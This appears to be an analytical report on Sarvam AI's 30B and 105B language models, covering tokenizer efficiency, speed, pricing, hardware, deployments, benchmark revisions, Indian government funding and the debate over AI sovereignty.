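Arimbur and colleagues didn't test Google's Gemma models. Sarvam's competitor Gnani did, and its *Technical Research Gnani.ai SLM / Tokeniser* (2026) reports average fertilities over four Indian languages of 2.01 for Sarvam 30B, 2.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.79 for GPT-OSS-20B. But its figures for Sarvam and Gemma are identical to four decimal places in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Two different tokenizers are unlikely to match so closely, so someone may have copied figures from one row into the other. It is therefore unclear whether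 Sarvam's tokenizer has any advantage over Gemma's.

Sarvam's tokenizer has a smaller advantage over OpenAI's on romanized text. On 13,732 Hinglish social media posts, Arimbur and colleagues counted 1.53 tokens per word for Sarvam's tokenizer and 1.61 for OpenAI's. With Sarvam's tokenizer, ten of eleven Indian languages took 9 to 37 per cent more tokens in Latin letters than in their own script. Sarvam's tokenizer is also weak on code. Shravan's tokenizer, which keeps OpenAI's rules for code, was 13 and 21 per cent more efficient on two sets of Python problems.

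### The same paragraph at two fertilities

The table compares the fertility of Sarvam and GPT-OSS-120B for a 100-word answer in Odia, assuming the same price and speed per token.

| | Fertility 2.0 | Fertility 6.79 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the answer | 200 | 679 |
| Cost of a million such answers at ₹25 per million tokens | ₹5,000 | ₹16,975 |
| Time to write one at 75 tokens per second | 2.7 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
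| Odia words that fit in a 128,000-token window | 64,000 | 18,900 |

On a phone call, a wait of nine seconds instead of three could make the caller hang up. In Hindi, where the two tokenizers are much closer, the difference would be about a third of a second.

### What Sarvam measured

In its March announcement, Sarvam AI reported speed gains for the 30B on three kinds of hardware. On NVIDIA's H100 processors, the model had 3 to 6 times the throughput of a "Qwen3 baseline", presumably Qwen3-30B. Throughput here means the tokens per second that one processor generates for all its users combined, compared at the same speed per user. The gain was 1.5 to 3 times on the cheaper L40S and 20 to 40 per cent on a MacBook Pro M3, though Sarvam doesn't name the baseline for either of these in the text. It says the lead grows to as much as 10 times in Indian languages once the tokenizer is counted.

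These gains come from the model's design, the software that runs it and the tokenizer. Sarvam rewrote much of the software for its own model and mentions no such work for Qwen3. The comparison was therefore probably between a model with tuned software and one without it, and the same effort on Qwen3 would remove part of the 3- to 6-fold gain.

NVIDIA's tests help isolate the effect of the software, because its engineers measured the same Sarvam model before and after their changes. The engineers were targeting voice calls, with prompts of 3,584 tokens and answers of 128. For 95 per cent of requests, the first token had to arrive within a second and later ones less than 15 milliseconds apart.

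The engineers found that the experts' heavy arithmetic was already efficient and that much of the avoidable delay came from smaller steps. By combining several operations into one, they cut the time taken to choose the experts from 560 microseconds per layer to 134. They also cut the time taken to prepare the queries and keys from 414 microseconds to 54. With these and smaller changes, the time per layer when the model reads a prompt fell from 3,432 microseconds to 2,575. This is a 25 per cent cut in time, which makes the layer 1.33 times as fast, though NVIDIA calls it a 34 per cent cut.

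Processing new prompts and generating answers in the same batch raised throughput by 15 per cent. Using separate processors for the two tasks increased the speed for each user to 1.5 times the baseline. NVIDIA puts the total speedup on H100s at 2 times. Moving to its newer Blackwell processor, with the weights compressed to about 4 bits each, doubled the speed again.

Sarvam's figures exclude the separation of reading and writing, so the comparable software gain is about 1.33 × 1.15, or 1.5 times. If the lead over Qwen3 is 3 times, the lower end of Sarvam's range, the model's design accounts for the remaining factor of 2. Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses 3.4 times as many tokens for Hindi as Sarvam's, and if Qwen3's is similar, the three parts give:

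1.5 (software) × 2 (design) × 3.4 (tokenizer) ≈ 10

This division is rough, since NVIDIA and Sarvam may have tested different workloads, but it reproduces Sarvam's figure of 10. The tokenizer would then contribute the most for Hindi.

Fewer active parameters explain only some of the speedup that comes from the model's design. Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-30B uses about 3 billion, a ratio of 1.25, though Sarvam's count leaves out its large output table. The rest probably comes from Sarvam 30B having 19 layers instead of 48 and storing a fifth as much data for each earlier token.

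The announcement gives no multiple for the 105B. In November, Faisal reported Sarvam's claim that the revised weights generate twice as many tokens per second on a single NVIDIA processor.

### The price of the 105B

Sarvam has changed the price of its online service several times. Prices are in rupees per million tokens, before tax. "Cached input" is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse, such as the fixed instructions at the start of every chat.

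| 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Free | Free | Free |
| July | ₹4 | ₹2.50 | ₹16 |
| Early November | ₹15 | ₹5 | ₹60 |
| Late November | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 |

Artificial Analysis recorded the free access on 2 April, and Sarvam AI's *Pricing* lists the July prices. Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* says the current prices are introductory and last through the end of 2026, but it gives no price for January. Input and output now cost much less than in early November but more than in July, while cached input costs a tenth of its July price.

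葉 reports that the average price fell from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, a cut of about two thirds, but does not give the mix of input and output tokens used. Under the common assumption of three input tokens per output token, the new price is also $0.15, but the old one is $0.28, so the cut would be about half.

The 30B cost ₹2.50 for input and ₹10 for output in July. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* shows that by August the company had marked the model as deprecated on its service and was directing customers to the 105B. The 30B, which Sarvam had presented as its cheap model for routine work, is now mainly for people who run it themselves.

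### Rivals at equal text length

Prices per token can be misleading when one model needs three times as many tokens as another for the same text. Arimbur and colleagues therefore estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats. They assumed 800 input and 400 output tokens per chat in English, and for other languages they multiplied these counts by each tokenizer's ratio. The table applies their method to the current prices of Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Sarvam's service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash splits plain text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 does. The other two rows are the researchers' own estimates.

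| Cost per month | English | Hindi | Odia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 105B, current price | ₹1,800 | ₹2,400 | ₹2,600 |
| Sarvam 105B, early November | ₹3,600 | ₹4,700 | ₹5,100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ₹3,300 | ₹9,300 | ₹18,500 |
| GPT-5 mini | ₹9,400 | ₹14,900 | ₹47,300 |

DeepSeek charges 2.2 times as much as Sarvam per output token, but the whole conversation costs 4 times as much in Hindi and 7 times as much in Odia. Even at the early November price, Sarvam was much cheaper for Indian languages, though slightly more expensive for English. DeepSeek's model is among the strongest open-weight models, so some customers will find it worth the extra cost.

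Sarvam's service also sells GLM-5.3 Flash at ₹13.50 for input and ₹45 for output, and Gemma 4 31B at ₹35 and ₹90. If these models use about as many tokens for English as the others, the same bot would cost ₹2,900 with GLM and ₹6,400 with Gemma. In Hindi, Gemma would cost 3.6 times as much as Sarvam's model if its tokenizer produces as many tokens as Sarvam's. A buyer would have to weigh that against Gemma's better results on most Indian-language tests.

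Sarvam says the 105B is less than a fifth of the price of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google has not published Gemini's tokenizer, so outsiders can't easily compare the cost of processing the same Hindi text with each model.

All these estimates leave out reasoning, which Sarvam AI bills as output. The main version of the 105B reasons by default. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the bot would cost another ₹2,500 a month, more than doubling the bill. A tokenizer built for Indian scripts also wouldn't lower the cost of any reasoning in English. Customers can turn reasoning off or choose the conversational version, which never reasons and costs the same per token.

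### The hardware for running the models

Anyone who runs the downloaded models needs enough memory to hold all the weights, plus some for the conversations. Compression saves memory by using fewer bits per parameter, but it may make the answers worse. The sizes below are calculated from the parameter counts, except the last, which 葉 reports.

| Model and format | Size of weights | Hardware that can hold them |
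| --- | --- | --- |
| 30B, 16-bit | 64 GB | One 80 GB H100 |
| 30B, 8-bit | 32 GB | One 48 GB L40S |
| 30B, 4-bit | About 17 GB | A laptop with at least 24 GB of memory |
| 105B, 16-bit | 212 GB | Four H100s |
| 105B, 8-bit | 106 GB | Two H100s |
| Revised 105B, 4-bit | 65 GB | One 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell |

Three H100s have just enough memory to hold the 105B at 16 bits, but the software normally divides the model's 64 attention heads equally among the processors, so four is the practical minimum. Vultr uses eight B200s, which are larger processors and leave far more memory for simultaneous users. For the 8-bit version, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* (2026) gives a command that splits the model across two processors. Users first had to patch vLLM, a widely used program for running models, because it didn't yet support the model's design. Vultr's instructions use a later, unpatched version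 of vLLM.

The compressed November weights make the biggest practical difference, because a bank or a government office can now run the 105B on a single workstation card. After loading the model, the card has about 31 gigabytes left. If the attention design is unchanged, that is enough memory to hold five conversations of 160,000 tokens, the revised model's stated maximum length, or about 200 conversations of 4,000 tokens. The card may still be too slow to answer 200 people at once.

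## Use in products and the revised 105B model

By early March, Sarvam was using the 30B to run Samvaad, its platform for telephone and chat agents, and the 105B to run Indus, its chat assistant. Sarvam withdrew the 30B from its online service in July. In November it updated the 105B with new weights, called Sarvam-105B-1711, which scored far higher than the old ones on the company's own tests of conversation and tool use. Public accounts of the products name large customers but give almost no results.

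### Samvaad and the withdrawal of the 30B

Mishra (2026), in *Sarvam AI open sources India-built 30B and 105B AI models*, reported on 10 March that Samvaad ran on the 30B. This use fits Sarvam AI's model card for the 30B, which describes a model that can handle voice calls in several languages while using tools. A voice agent also needs speech recognition to turn the caller's words into text and speech synthesis to read the language model's reply aloud. A misheard name can spoil a call that the language model would have handled well, so call quality is only indirect evidence about the 30B.

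At first, Sarvam ran these agents itself. In July it opened the system to outside developers as Conversations, which it renamed Voice Agents a month later, according to Sarvam AI's changelog. The changelog doesn't use the name Samvaad, but the description matches. Customers can now build an agent, connect it to a phone line and monitor its calls. A newer feature, still in beta, divides a campaign's calls among two to five versions of an agent. This could produce good evidence because all the versions face similar callers, but it compares Sarvam agents only with each other, not with human staff or rival products.

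In the same month, Sarvam removed the 30B from its chat interface after about four months. It had introduced the 30B as the model for a billion conversations a day. In June, Sarvam still listed it as a supported model with a 64,000-token window. The company had just withdrawn Sarvam-M and advised that model's users to move to the 30B or the 105B, so anyone who chose the 30B had to move again within weeks.

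The only reason Sarvam AI gives is that the 105B performs better "across all tasks". The October study by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat supports this for one skill that matters in customer service, following exact instructions in Indian languages. But the 105B uses about four times as many parameters for each token.

Sarvam now offers a conversational version of the 105B for phone calls, with a 32,000-token context window. It answers without reasoning first, which spares callers a wait. 葉 reports that the revised 105B was also running in Samvaad by November.

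### Indus and the named customers

The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta* described Indus as a limited beta running on the 105B model. Sarvam has since expanded from chat to office work. In July it opened a workspace, now called Cowork, that connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub and can run tasks on a schedule.

The largest planned use with a published number of users is in Maharashtra. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reported on 13 August that the state had approved Indus for about 2,500 officials, who are to use it to draft notes and replies, translate documents, summarise government schemes and make scanned records searchable. Sarvam says the data will stay in India and the state will be able to inspect the systems. The approval doesn't show how many officials actually use Indus or how often they have to correct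 its drafts.

Other customers have less detailed plans or reports:

- NVIDIA names the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, which uses Sarvam's technology for spoken feedback and fraud alerts. It also names Tata Capital and Infosys, for identity checks, sales and customer support by phone and WhatsApp.
- The headquarters that coordinates India's three armed services signed a memorandum with Sarvam in October on AI for operations, training and decision-making, according to an Industry Wired report carried by the jobs site Simplify.
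- Entire, a platform for software developers founded by GitHub's former chief executive, will run coding agents on models that Sarvam develops and serves, as IANS reported on 25 November.

None of these accounts identifies the model in use. The omission matters most for Entire, because Sarvam's service also hosts other companies' models, some of which are better at programming than the 105B.

NVIDIA's account is also weak evidence of quality because it is a case study by a supplier, which chooses the customers it writes about and has no reason to include a failed project. NVIDIA writes that Sarvam "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians", but that is India's whole population and can't be a count of users. It doesn't report the number of calls, the share of problems solved without human help, or a comparison with what the customers used before. The list does show that large organisations were willing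 to try Sarvam's products.

### Downloads

In May, Sarvam AI's Hugging Face page for the 105B showed 19,440 downloads in the previous month. That is a respectable number for a model that needs several expensive processors, and it suggests more interest than Sarvam-M attracted with its 23 downloads in two days. The page also listed five compressed versions of the model. None of Hugging Face's partner hosting companies offered the 105B, although 34 users had asked for one to.

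Download counts don't measure use well. One developer may download a model many times while setting up machines, and automated systems can download it without anyone using it. But a bank could download it once and serve thousands of employees. The counts also leave out use through Indus and through Sarvam's online service, as well as downloads from the government's repository.

According to Free Press Journal, Sarvam reported that customers had digitised more than 35 million pages since February with Sarvam Vision, a separate model that reads scanned documents. This figure is not evidence that people use the 105B.

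### A report from months of use

The most detailed user report is The Iris Lab's *The Indic model file* (2026), published on 6 July by a company that sells customer-support software. The company's staff ran a Sarvam model for months on a fixed set of tests and on real support conversations, and compared the model's replies with what a human agent would have written.

They found it warmer and more natural in Hinglish than any leading model they tried. They thought the leading models' Hindi was correct but slightly foreign, like a textbook's. This agrees with the October study, in which both Sarvam models wrote Indian languages better than most models of their size.

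The staff also found several faults. In Hindi, the verb shows the speaker's gender, so a woman says "main karti hoon" for "I do" and a man says "main karta hoon". Unless the prompt specified a gender, the Sarvam model drifted towards the feminine form, even when the company had given the agent a different persona. Tests in English would not reveal this fault. The model also tended to lose track of long tasks that required a series of tool calls, so the company passed those tasks to a stronger model.

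Some failures came from the company's instructions. A prompt telling the model to sell led it to look for objections to overcome, so it misread "shukriya", a plain thank-you. With a neutral prompt, it interpreted the same message correctly.

The model's stated confidence was useless because wrong answers generally came with high confidence as often as right ones. It once gave an irrelevant answer with a confidence of 0.9. The 105B's score of −60 on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises guessing, suggests the same weakness.

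The Iris Lab's report is more useful than a case study because it includes failures that readers can try to reproduce. But it covers only one company's experience, gives no error rates or number of conversations, and advertises the company's software. It also doesn't identify the model. The price it mentions, a few rupees per million input tokens, fits the prices of both the 30B and the 105B at the time, and part of the testing may have used Sarvam-M.

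### Prism, a model for quick decisions

In early November, Sarvam released Prism, a model built on the 105B that chooses among given options instead of writing a reply. A company might use it to decide whether a customer's message should go to billing, technical support or complaints. Prism returns a probability for each option, according to Sarvam AI's changelog, whereas the confidence figures in the Iris Lab's tests were part of the text the model wrote.

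In Sarvam's tests, Prism averaged 71.8 across three benchmarks and responded in 44 milliseconds on an NVIDIA B200, one of the most powerful processors available, according to *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*, an ANI news agency report in Free Press Journal. A model that writes 75 tokens per second would produce about three tokens in that time. The 44 milliseconds covers only the model's response on that processor, so customers should expect a longer wait because of network delays and, on phone calls, speech recognition.

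Sarvam tested 25 decision models with response times below 100 milliseconds, and reports that Prism did best. Slower models may score higher. On Sarvam's own Indian-language benchmark, Prism scored 82.5, against 75 for Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and 70.8 for a model called Jev 1.14.

The probabilities could be more useful than the speed, because a company can let the model act when its confidence is high and send the other cases to staff. Among answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, Prism was wrong 2.2 per cent of the time in English and 4.4 per cent in Indian languages. Both error rates were lower than its confidence implied, so the model was underconfident on these answers.

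How much work this saves depends on how often Prism is at least 90 per cent confident, which the report doesn't state. If a company receives 1,000 messages in Indian languages and Prism is that confident about 600 of them, it will misdirect about 26 and leave 400 to staff. If it is that confident about only 100, it will misdirect about four and leave 900 to staff.

Sarvam reports that changing the order of the options never changed Prism's answer in 2,000 questions, but this doesn't show that Prism is free of the bias, common in models, towards whichever option comes first. The software put the options into a fixed order before Prism scored them, so Prism received the same text each time and would be expected to give the same answer even if it strongly favoured the first option. Sorting the options is still a sensible way to make answers consistent.

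### What changed in November

Sarvam released the revised 105B on 22 November, with the same number of parameters as the original. Faisal reports that Sarvam claimed better reasoning, tool use and Indian-language ability, and Kanchwala also lists instruction following and office tasks.

Neither report explains which stages of training Sarvam repeated. Developers usually teach these skills in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Sarvam probably kept the pre-trained model and redid some or all of the later stages. If so, much of the February model's weakness in these skills came from its later training rather than its size or design.

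Kumar called the new version "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". Flash-Lite is Google's line of small, cheap models, a tier below Flash. In February he had compared the 105B with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from a higher tier but an older generation.

The table combines the scores that 葉 and Kanchwala report.

| | Original 105B | Sarvam-105B-1711 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-6 Luna |
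| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight conversational-agent tests | 42.6 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| Indian-language measure | 30.1 | 79.1 | – | – |

The scores for the two Sarvam versions come from the company's internal tests. Kanchwala took the rivals' scores from a post on X by a user named Pratham. That post gives the same figure for the revised model as Sarvam does, so Pratham was probably repeating the company's comparison, and his post doesn't independently confirm it.

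A gain of 31.3 points is too large to be chance if the tests are of ordinary length. Comparing two versions of one model also avoids some of the problems in Sarvam's earlier tables, where the rivals' scores often came from other testers. But Sarvam chose the eight tests and may have chosen ones similar to the tasks it had just trained the model on, so the gain on other tasks could be much smaller.

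The improvement doesn't come from Indian languages alone. Even if the Indian-language measure is one of the eight tests, the other seven must have risen by almost 29 points on average:

(8 × 31.3 − 49.0) / 7 ≈ 28.8

The comparison with Gemini depends more on the choice of tests. The two averages differ by a negligible 0.1, but the models could still have very different strengths. Sarvam's revised model could be ten points ahead on four of the eight tests and ten behind on the other four. If several of the tests are in Indian languages, it could match Gemini overall while trailing it in English.

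Sarvam also claimed that the model sets a new "Pareto frontier", meaning that no rival in its comparison is both cheaper and more accurate. A model can meet that standard by being cheap, even if it doesn't have the highest score.

### What the low starting scores imply

In March, Sarvam presented the 105B as especially strong at using tools. It scored 68.3 on Tau2, a customer-service benchmark, higher than every other model in Sarvam's tables. By November, the company was reporting an average of only 42.6 for the same weights on tests of conversational agents.

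Both figures can be right if the new tests are harder or cover different skills. Tau2 would be a natural choice for the new set. If Sarvam included it and the original model scored 68.3 again, the average of the other seven tests would have been:

(8 × 42.6 − 68.3) / 7 ≈ 39

Different settings could also explain part of the gap. Sarvam tested the original model with reasoning in March. The model would probably do worse without reasoning, which is how phone agents run.

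Outside evidence also suggests that the February model was an unreliable agent. It completed 2 of 132 attempts on Terminal-Bench Hard, and the Iris Lab saw a Sarvam model lose track of what it was doing in long tasks. The February model did do well on Tau2, but that result was a poor guide to its agentic work in general. Customers who used the 105B between March and November were using this weaker version.

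### The Indian-language score and the 90 per cent win rate

The original model's score of 30.1 on the Indian-language measure is compatible with its 90 per cent win rate in Sarvam's earlier comparison, because a win rate depends on the opponents.

Sarvam doesn't explain what the newer measure is. It could be the share of tasks done correctly, a judge's grade or a win rate against a stronger model. In any of these cases, 79.1 can't be compared with the earlier 90, so the lower number doesn't mean the revised model is worse than the original. The newer pair of figures is better evidence of improvement because Sarvam reports both versions on the same measure. The 90 per cent figure shows only that the original did well against its rivals of early 2026.

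### Old scores beside the new weights

Sarvam AI's documentation doesn't make this distinction. On 28 November, its page for the 105B named the 1711 weights as current but still listed 98.6 on Math500, 49.5 on BrowseComp and the 90 per cent win rate. A July version of the page already had all three figures, so they can't be results for the November weights. Retraining a model for conversation can make it worse at other tasks, and these figures don't show whether the revised 105B is still as good at maths.

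Many customers couldn't reproduce the maths scores because Sarvam's online service limits the length of answers. Sarvam allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer in its maths tests, including the reasoning. Only the Business plan allows that many. The limit is 4,096 tokens on the Starter plan and 16,384 on the Pro plan, and a hard competition problem can take more than either.

The sources also disagree about the revised model's context window, which is 160,000 tokens according to 葉 and 128,000 according to the documentation. Both may be right, because the documentation describes the online service and 葉 may be describing the downloadable files. For the online service, then, 128,000 is the safer figure for planning. Sarvam may have reached the larger number without new training, by raising the stated limit to the full range of the original 105B's YaRN setting. If Sarvam first trained that model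 on texts of 4,096 tokens, the setting extends its range to 163,840 tokens, which is 160 × 1,024, or 160K in the units developers often use.

Customers of that service did not need to change their software because Sarvam kept the same model names. The names now refer to different weights, so a company that tested the 105B in October has to repeat its tests. A company that needs the model to stay the same can download a set of weights and run it on its own machines.

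### Outside evidence on the revision

The day after the release, Artificial Analysis listed the 105B without any benchmark results. The October study by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat is the closest thing to an outside test, if they tested an early form of the revision. The version they tested came close to Google's Gemma 4 31B at following instructions in Indian languages. Kanchwala writes that Sarvam's revised model also performs similarly to Gemma 4 31B in the November comparison, which roughly agrees with the October study.

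The October study didn't include the February weights, so it can't confirm the size of the improvement. An outside tester could check the size by running both sets of published weights on the same tasks, with the same software and answer limits.

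## Public funding and the dispute over sovereignty

According to press reports, the Indian government agreed to cover ₹98.68 crore of Sarvam's bill for training chips, or about $10 million (a crore is ten million). In return, the government received securities that may become a small shareholding. The support became controversial in November 2026, when Sarvam opened a service offering mostly Chinese models. People on both sides of the dispute use the word "sovereign", in at least four different senses.

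### What the state gave

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. For computing, it mostly pays part of the bill for approved users to use chips owned by private cloud companies, at prices the government sets by tender, rather than buying chips itself. In early 2025 the government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025) announced that the Mission would pay up to 40 per cent of the bill and was inviting proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on).

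The government chose Sarvam that April and had chosen 12 teams by February 2026. Sarvam was to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, according to veda.ng, a website that compared official releases and parliamentary answers about the Mission. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam got the largest allocation of the first four teams. It received 4,096 H100 processors from the data-centre company Yotta, and a subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore of the ₹246.71 crore bill.

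These figures fit together. The subsidy is 40 per cent of the bill, and press reports give the period as six months, or about 4,380 hours:

4,096 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 17.9 million chip-hours

₹246.71 crore / 17.9 million ≈ ₹138 per chip-hour

In the government's May 2025 tender, the lowest price for an H100 on monthly terms was ₹134 an hour, so the bill is about what six months of continuous use would cost. Business Standard (2026) quotes ₹65 an hour for the Mission's chips, but veda.ng found that this price applies to weaker processors. The final pre-training runs probably took less than two of the 26 weeks, which would leave most of the time for experiments, later stages of training and other models. A record of how Sarvam used those hours would be better evidence of value for money than the size of the subsidy.

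Official documents confirm the total but not how much of it the state covered. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a background paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which suggests that the state covered the full cost. Another paper from the bureau describes support of up to 25 per cent of computing costs, "through a mix of grants and equity". An unnamed source told Outlook Business that builders of foundation models get 100 per cent, and that the 40 per cent rate is for other work.

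The government may also not have paid all of the subsidy it committed. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy institute Takshashila, describes over ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidies as disbursed. But the Mission had received only ₹401 crore by 9 February 2026, according to a government answer in parliament that veda.ng examined, so it can't have paid out that much.

### The funding round and the government's stake

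Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reports that the company's largest funding round had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million by 15 June, at a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money. The Indian IT company HCLTech led with $150 million, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The American firm Bessemer joined, and the earlier investors Khosla Ventures and Peak XV invested more. Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had added $75 million by August, which took the round to $309 million.

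HCLTech disclosed that it would pay $150 million for 10.46 per cent of Sarvam, PropNewsTime reported. That implies a valuation of $1,434 million, which is $1.5 billion minus the $66 million still to come. Adding NVIDIA's $75 million gives $1,509 million, the valuation Dhruvaraj reports. If NVIDIA paid the same price per share, it now owns about 5 per cent of Sarvam, and HCLTech's share has fallen to just under 10 per cent.

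The government's stake would be smaller. Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*, citing the Economic Times, reports that Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, loans that must eventually turn into shares, in return for the subsidised computing. Officials expected these to become 1 to 2 per cent of the company during the funding round. In August, veda.ng still listed the contracts and any conversion as unverified.

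At the round's valuation, 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam is worth $15 million to $30 million. The whole computing bill, about $26 million, would buy 1.7 per cent, but the 40 per cent subsidy would buy only 0.7 per cent. So either the debentures convert at a lower price than other investors paid, which is common, or the state covered more than 40 per cent of the bill. The second explanation would fit the background paper and Outlook Business' unnamed source, but only the contracts could show which is correct.

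Apart from shares, Sarvam's main known obligation was to deliver the model. The model has 105 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, and its licence lets anyone use the weights, which seems close enough to what Sarvam owed. Nobody has published performance targets for it. In May 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, urged the next group of teams to aim for a place in the world's top five in their sectors, but this was not a contract term (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

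### Kumar's account of the money

In November, Kumar answered questions about the support and said, according to Faisal, that the government paid Sarvam nothing directly. The subsidies went to cloud providers, which gave about 20 startups a 40 per cent discount, and Sarvam used its discounted chips to train the 105B. The company added that its subsidised access ended in March 2026.

This agrees with how the Mission works and with the reported figures, but the benefit to Sarvam is the same whoever received the government's payment. If the discount was the only support, Sarvam got ₹246.71 crore worth of computing for ₹148 crore. That was still more than three times its revenue of ₹45.1 crore in the financial year to March 2026, so training remained expensive for the company. Kumar's account, as Faisal gives it, leaves out the debentures.

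The end date is harder to reconcile with the government's own statements. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that on 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, told reporters the government was "continuing to support" Sarvam as it worked towards a trillion-parameter model. Both can be true if the first allocation of chips ended in March and the new support either takes another form or has been approved but not begun, but Krishnan didn't explain which.

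### Four meanings of "sovereign"

The government's background paper describes Sarvam's platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". This description combines several claims, and some can be true of a model when others are not. The table compares Sarvam's two models with a Chinese model that Sarvam hosts.

| Meaning | Sarvam 30B and 105B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Token Factory |
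| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in India | Yes | No |
| Owned in India | An Indian company with large foreign investors | No |
| Run on Indian servers | Yes for the 105B; the 30B only if a user hosts it there | Yes |
| Free of foreign parts | No | No |

Training is the clearest case. Sarvam used Yotta's processors in India, and the evidence that it started from random parameters is good.

Sarvam's founders are Indian and still run the company, and an Indian firm led the funding round, but NVIDIA, Khosla Ventures and Bessemer are American. Public accounts of the round don't show how much of the company the founders still own. Ownership matters less to users than it seems to, because the Apache licence lets a ministry that has downloaded the 105B keep running it even if a foreign company buys Sarvam. Companies in China or the United States have the same rights under the licence.

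Whoever runs a model decides where it runs. Sarvam serves the 105B from India but withdrew the 30B from its service in July, so an Indian customer who wants to run the 30B in India has to arrange hosting there. Location is the only one of the four meanings of sovereignty that DeepSeek's model meets.

Both Sarvam models depend on foreign technology. NVIDIA supplied the processors, the InfiniBand network that connects them and the Megatron-LM training software. The 105B's attention follows a published DeepSeek design, and Sarvam trained both models with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Nobody can withdraw the published methods, and the installed processors will keep working. Future chip purchases are the most vulnerable because the United States could restrict exports. Using Indian training data would not reduce that risk.

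### Token Factory

Sarvam launched Token Factory on 16 November. Customers send text to any of eight models through one interface and pay by the token, while Sarvam runs the models on processors in India. Sarvam built the interface to match OpenAI's, so developers can switch to it with few changes. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven of the models: Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) identifies the eighth as a Qwen model from Alibaba, which brings the number of Chinese models to six.

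Sarvam had already announced plans for an India-hosted service for "leading AI models" in July, when its co-founder Vivek Raghavan spoke of "token sovereignty", meaning that India should do more of its own AI computing. The backlash began only when Sarvam released the catalogue. On 17 November, the day after the launch, Raghavan told a conference in Bengaluru that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence". Hosting DeepSeek in India keeps the data in the country but still relies on a foreign model.

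The critics' best argument is that public support for Sarvam left less for others. High-end chips are scarce, and the Mission directed most of its help to a few companies so that India would have its own models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite a count by the news site ThePrint of computing subsidies approved up to 8 October. Builders of foundation models got about 83 per cent of the money, while researchers and students got 0.8 per cent. Sarvam was one of the favoured companies and has a core model team of about 15 people, so it should arguably spend its time on work nobody else in India is doing. Many firms can host DeepSeek, and each customer who chooses it when Sarvam offers both models makes the 105B a little harder to justify.

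The evidence is against some critics' further claim that public money is subsidising chips that mainly host Chinese models, though Bordoloi, who mostly defends Sarvam, grants that in a way it is. The founders told Bloomberg that private money paid for all of the service's chips (*Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*, Business Standard, 2026), and the subsidised access had ended eight months before the launch. Krishnan also found no misuse, but he relied partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so this wasn't an independent audit.

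Kumar answers the stronger argument by saying that hosting and training don't conflict, because selling tokens pays for models. Sarvam reports serving 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. If customers paid an average of just ₹1 per million tokens, that would bring in ₹16 crore a year, over a third of last year's revenue. The work overlaps too, because software that serves models cheaply also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning.

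I see no evidence here of a conflict in principle, but engineers and chips are limited, and a service with paying customers tends to get both first.

 

Sarvam could answer the doubt by publishing how it divides its processors between the two.

The data argument for Token Factory is sound but limited. A file of weights can't send anything to China by itself, so what happens to a customer's text depends on the company running the model. But being based in India doesn't make that company secure. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that charge about $1,000 a terabyte for prompts and answers taken from hosting providers, some containing passwords and details of banks' internal networks. They point out that India has no mature security standard for such providers. Running a model locally also doesn't change what it learned, so a ministry would still need to test how a Chinese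 model answers questions on topics such as the disputed border.

### The trillion-parameter model

At its developer conference in late July, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company is training it from scratch in India for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months, by the end of January 2027. In late November Krishnan still described it as work in progress, and Sarvam had not released it by early December.

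The computing looks manageable. Suppose the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 does, and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about five times what pre-training the 105B took. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. At 30 per cent efficiency, 2,000 B200s would finish the run in about 33 days if none were serving customers. Trial runs, failures and reinforcement learning would add to that time, perhaps several times over.

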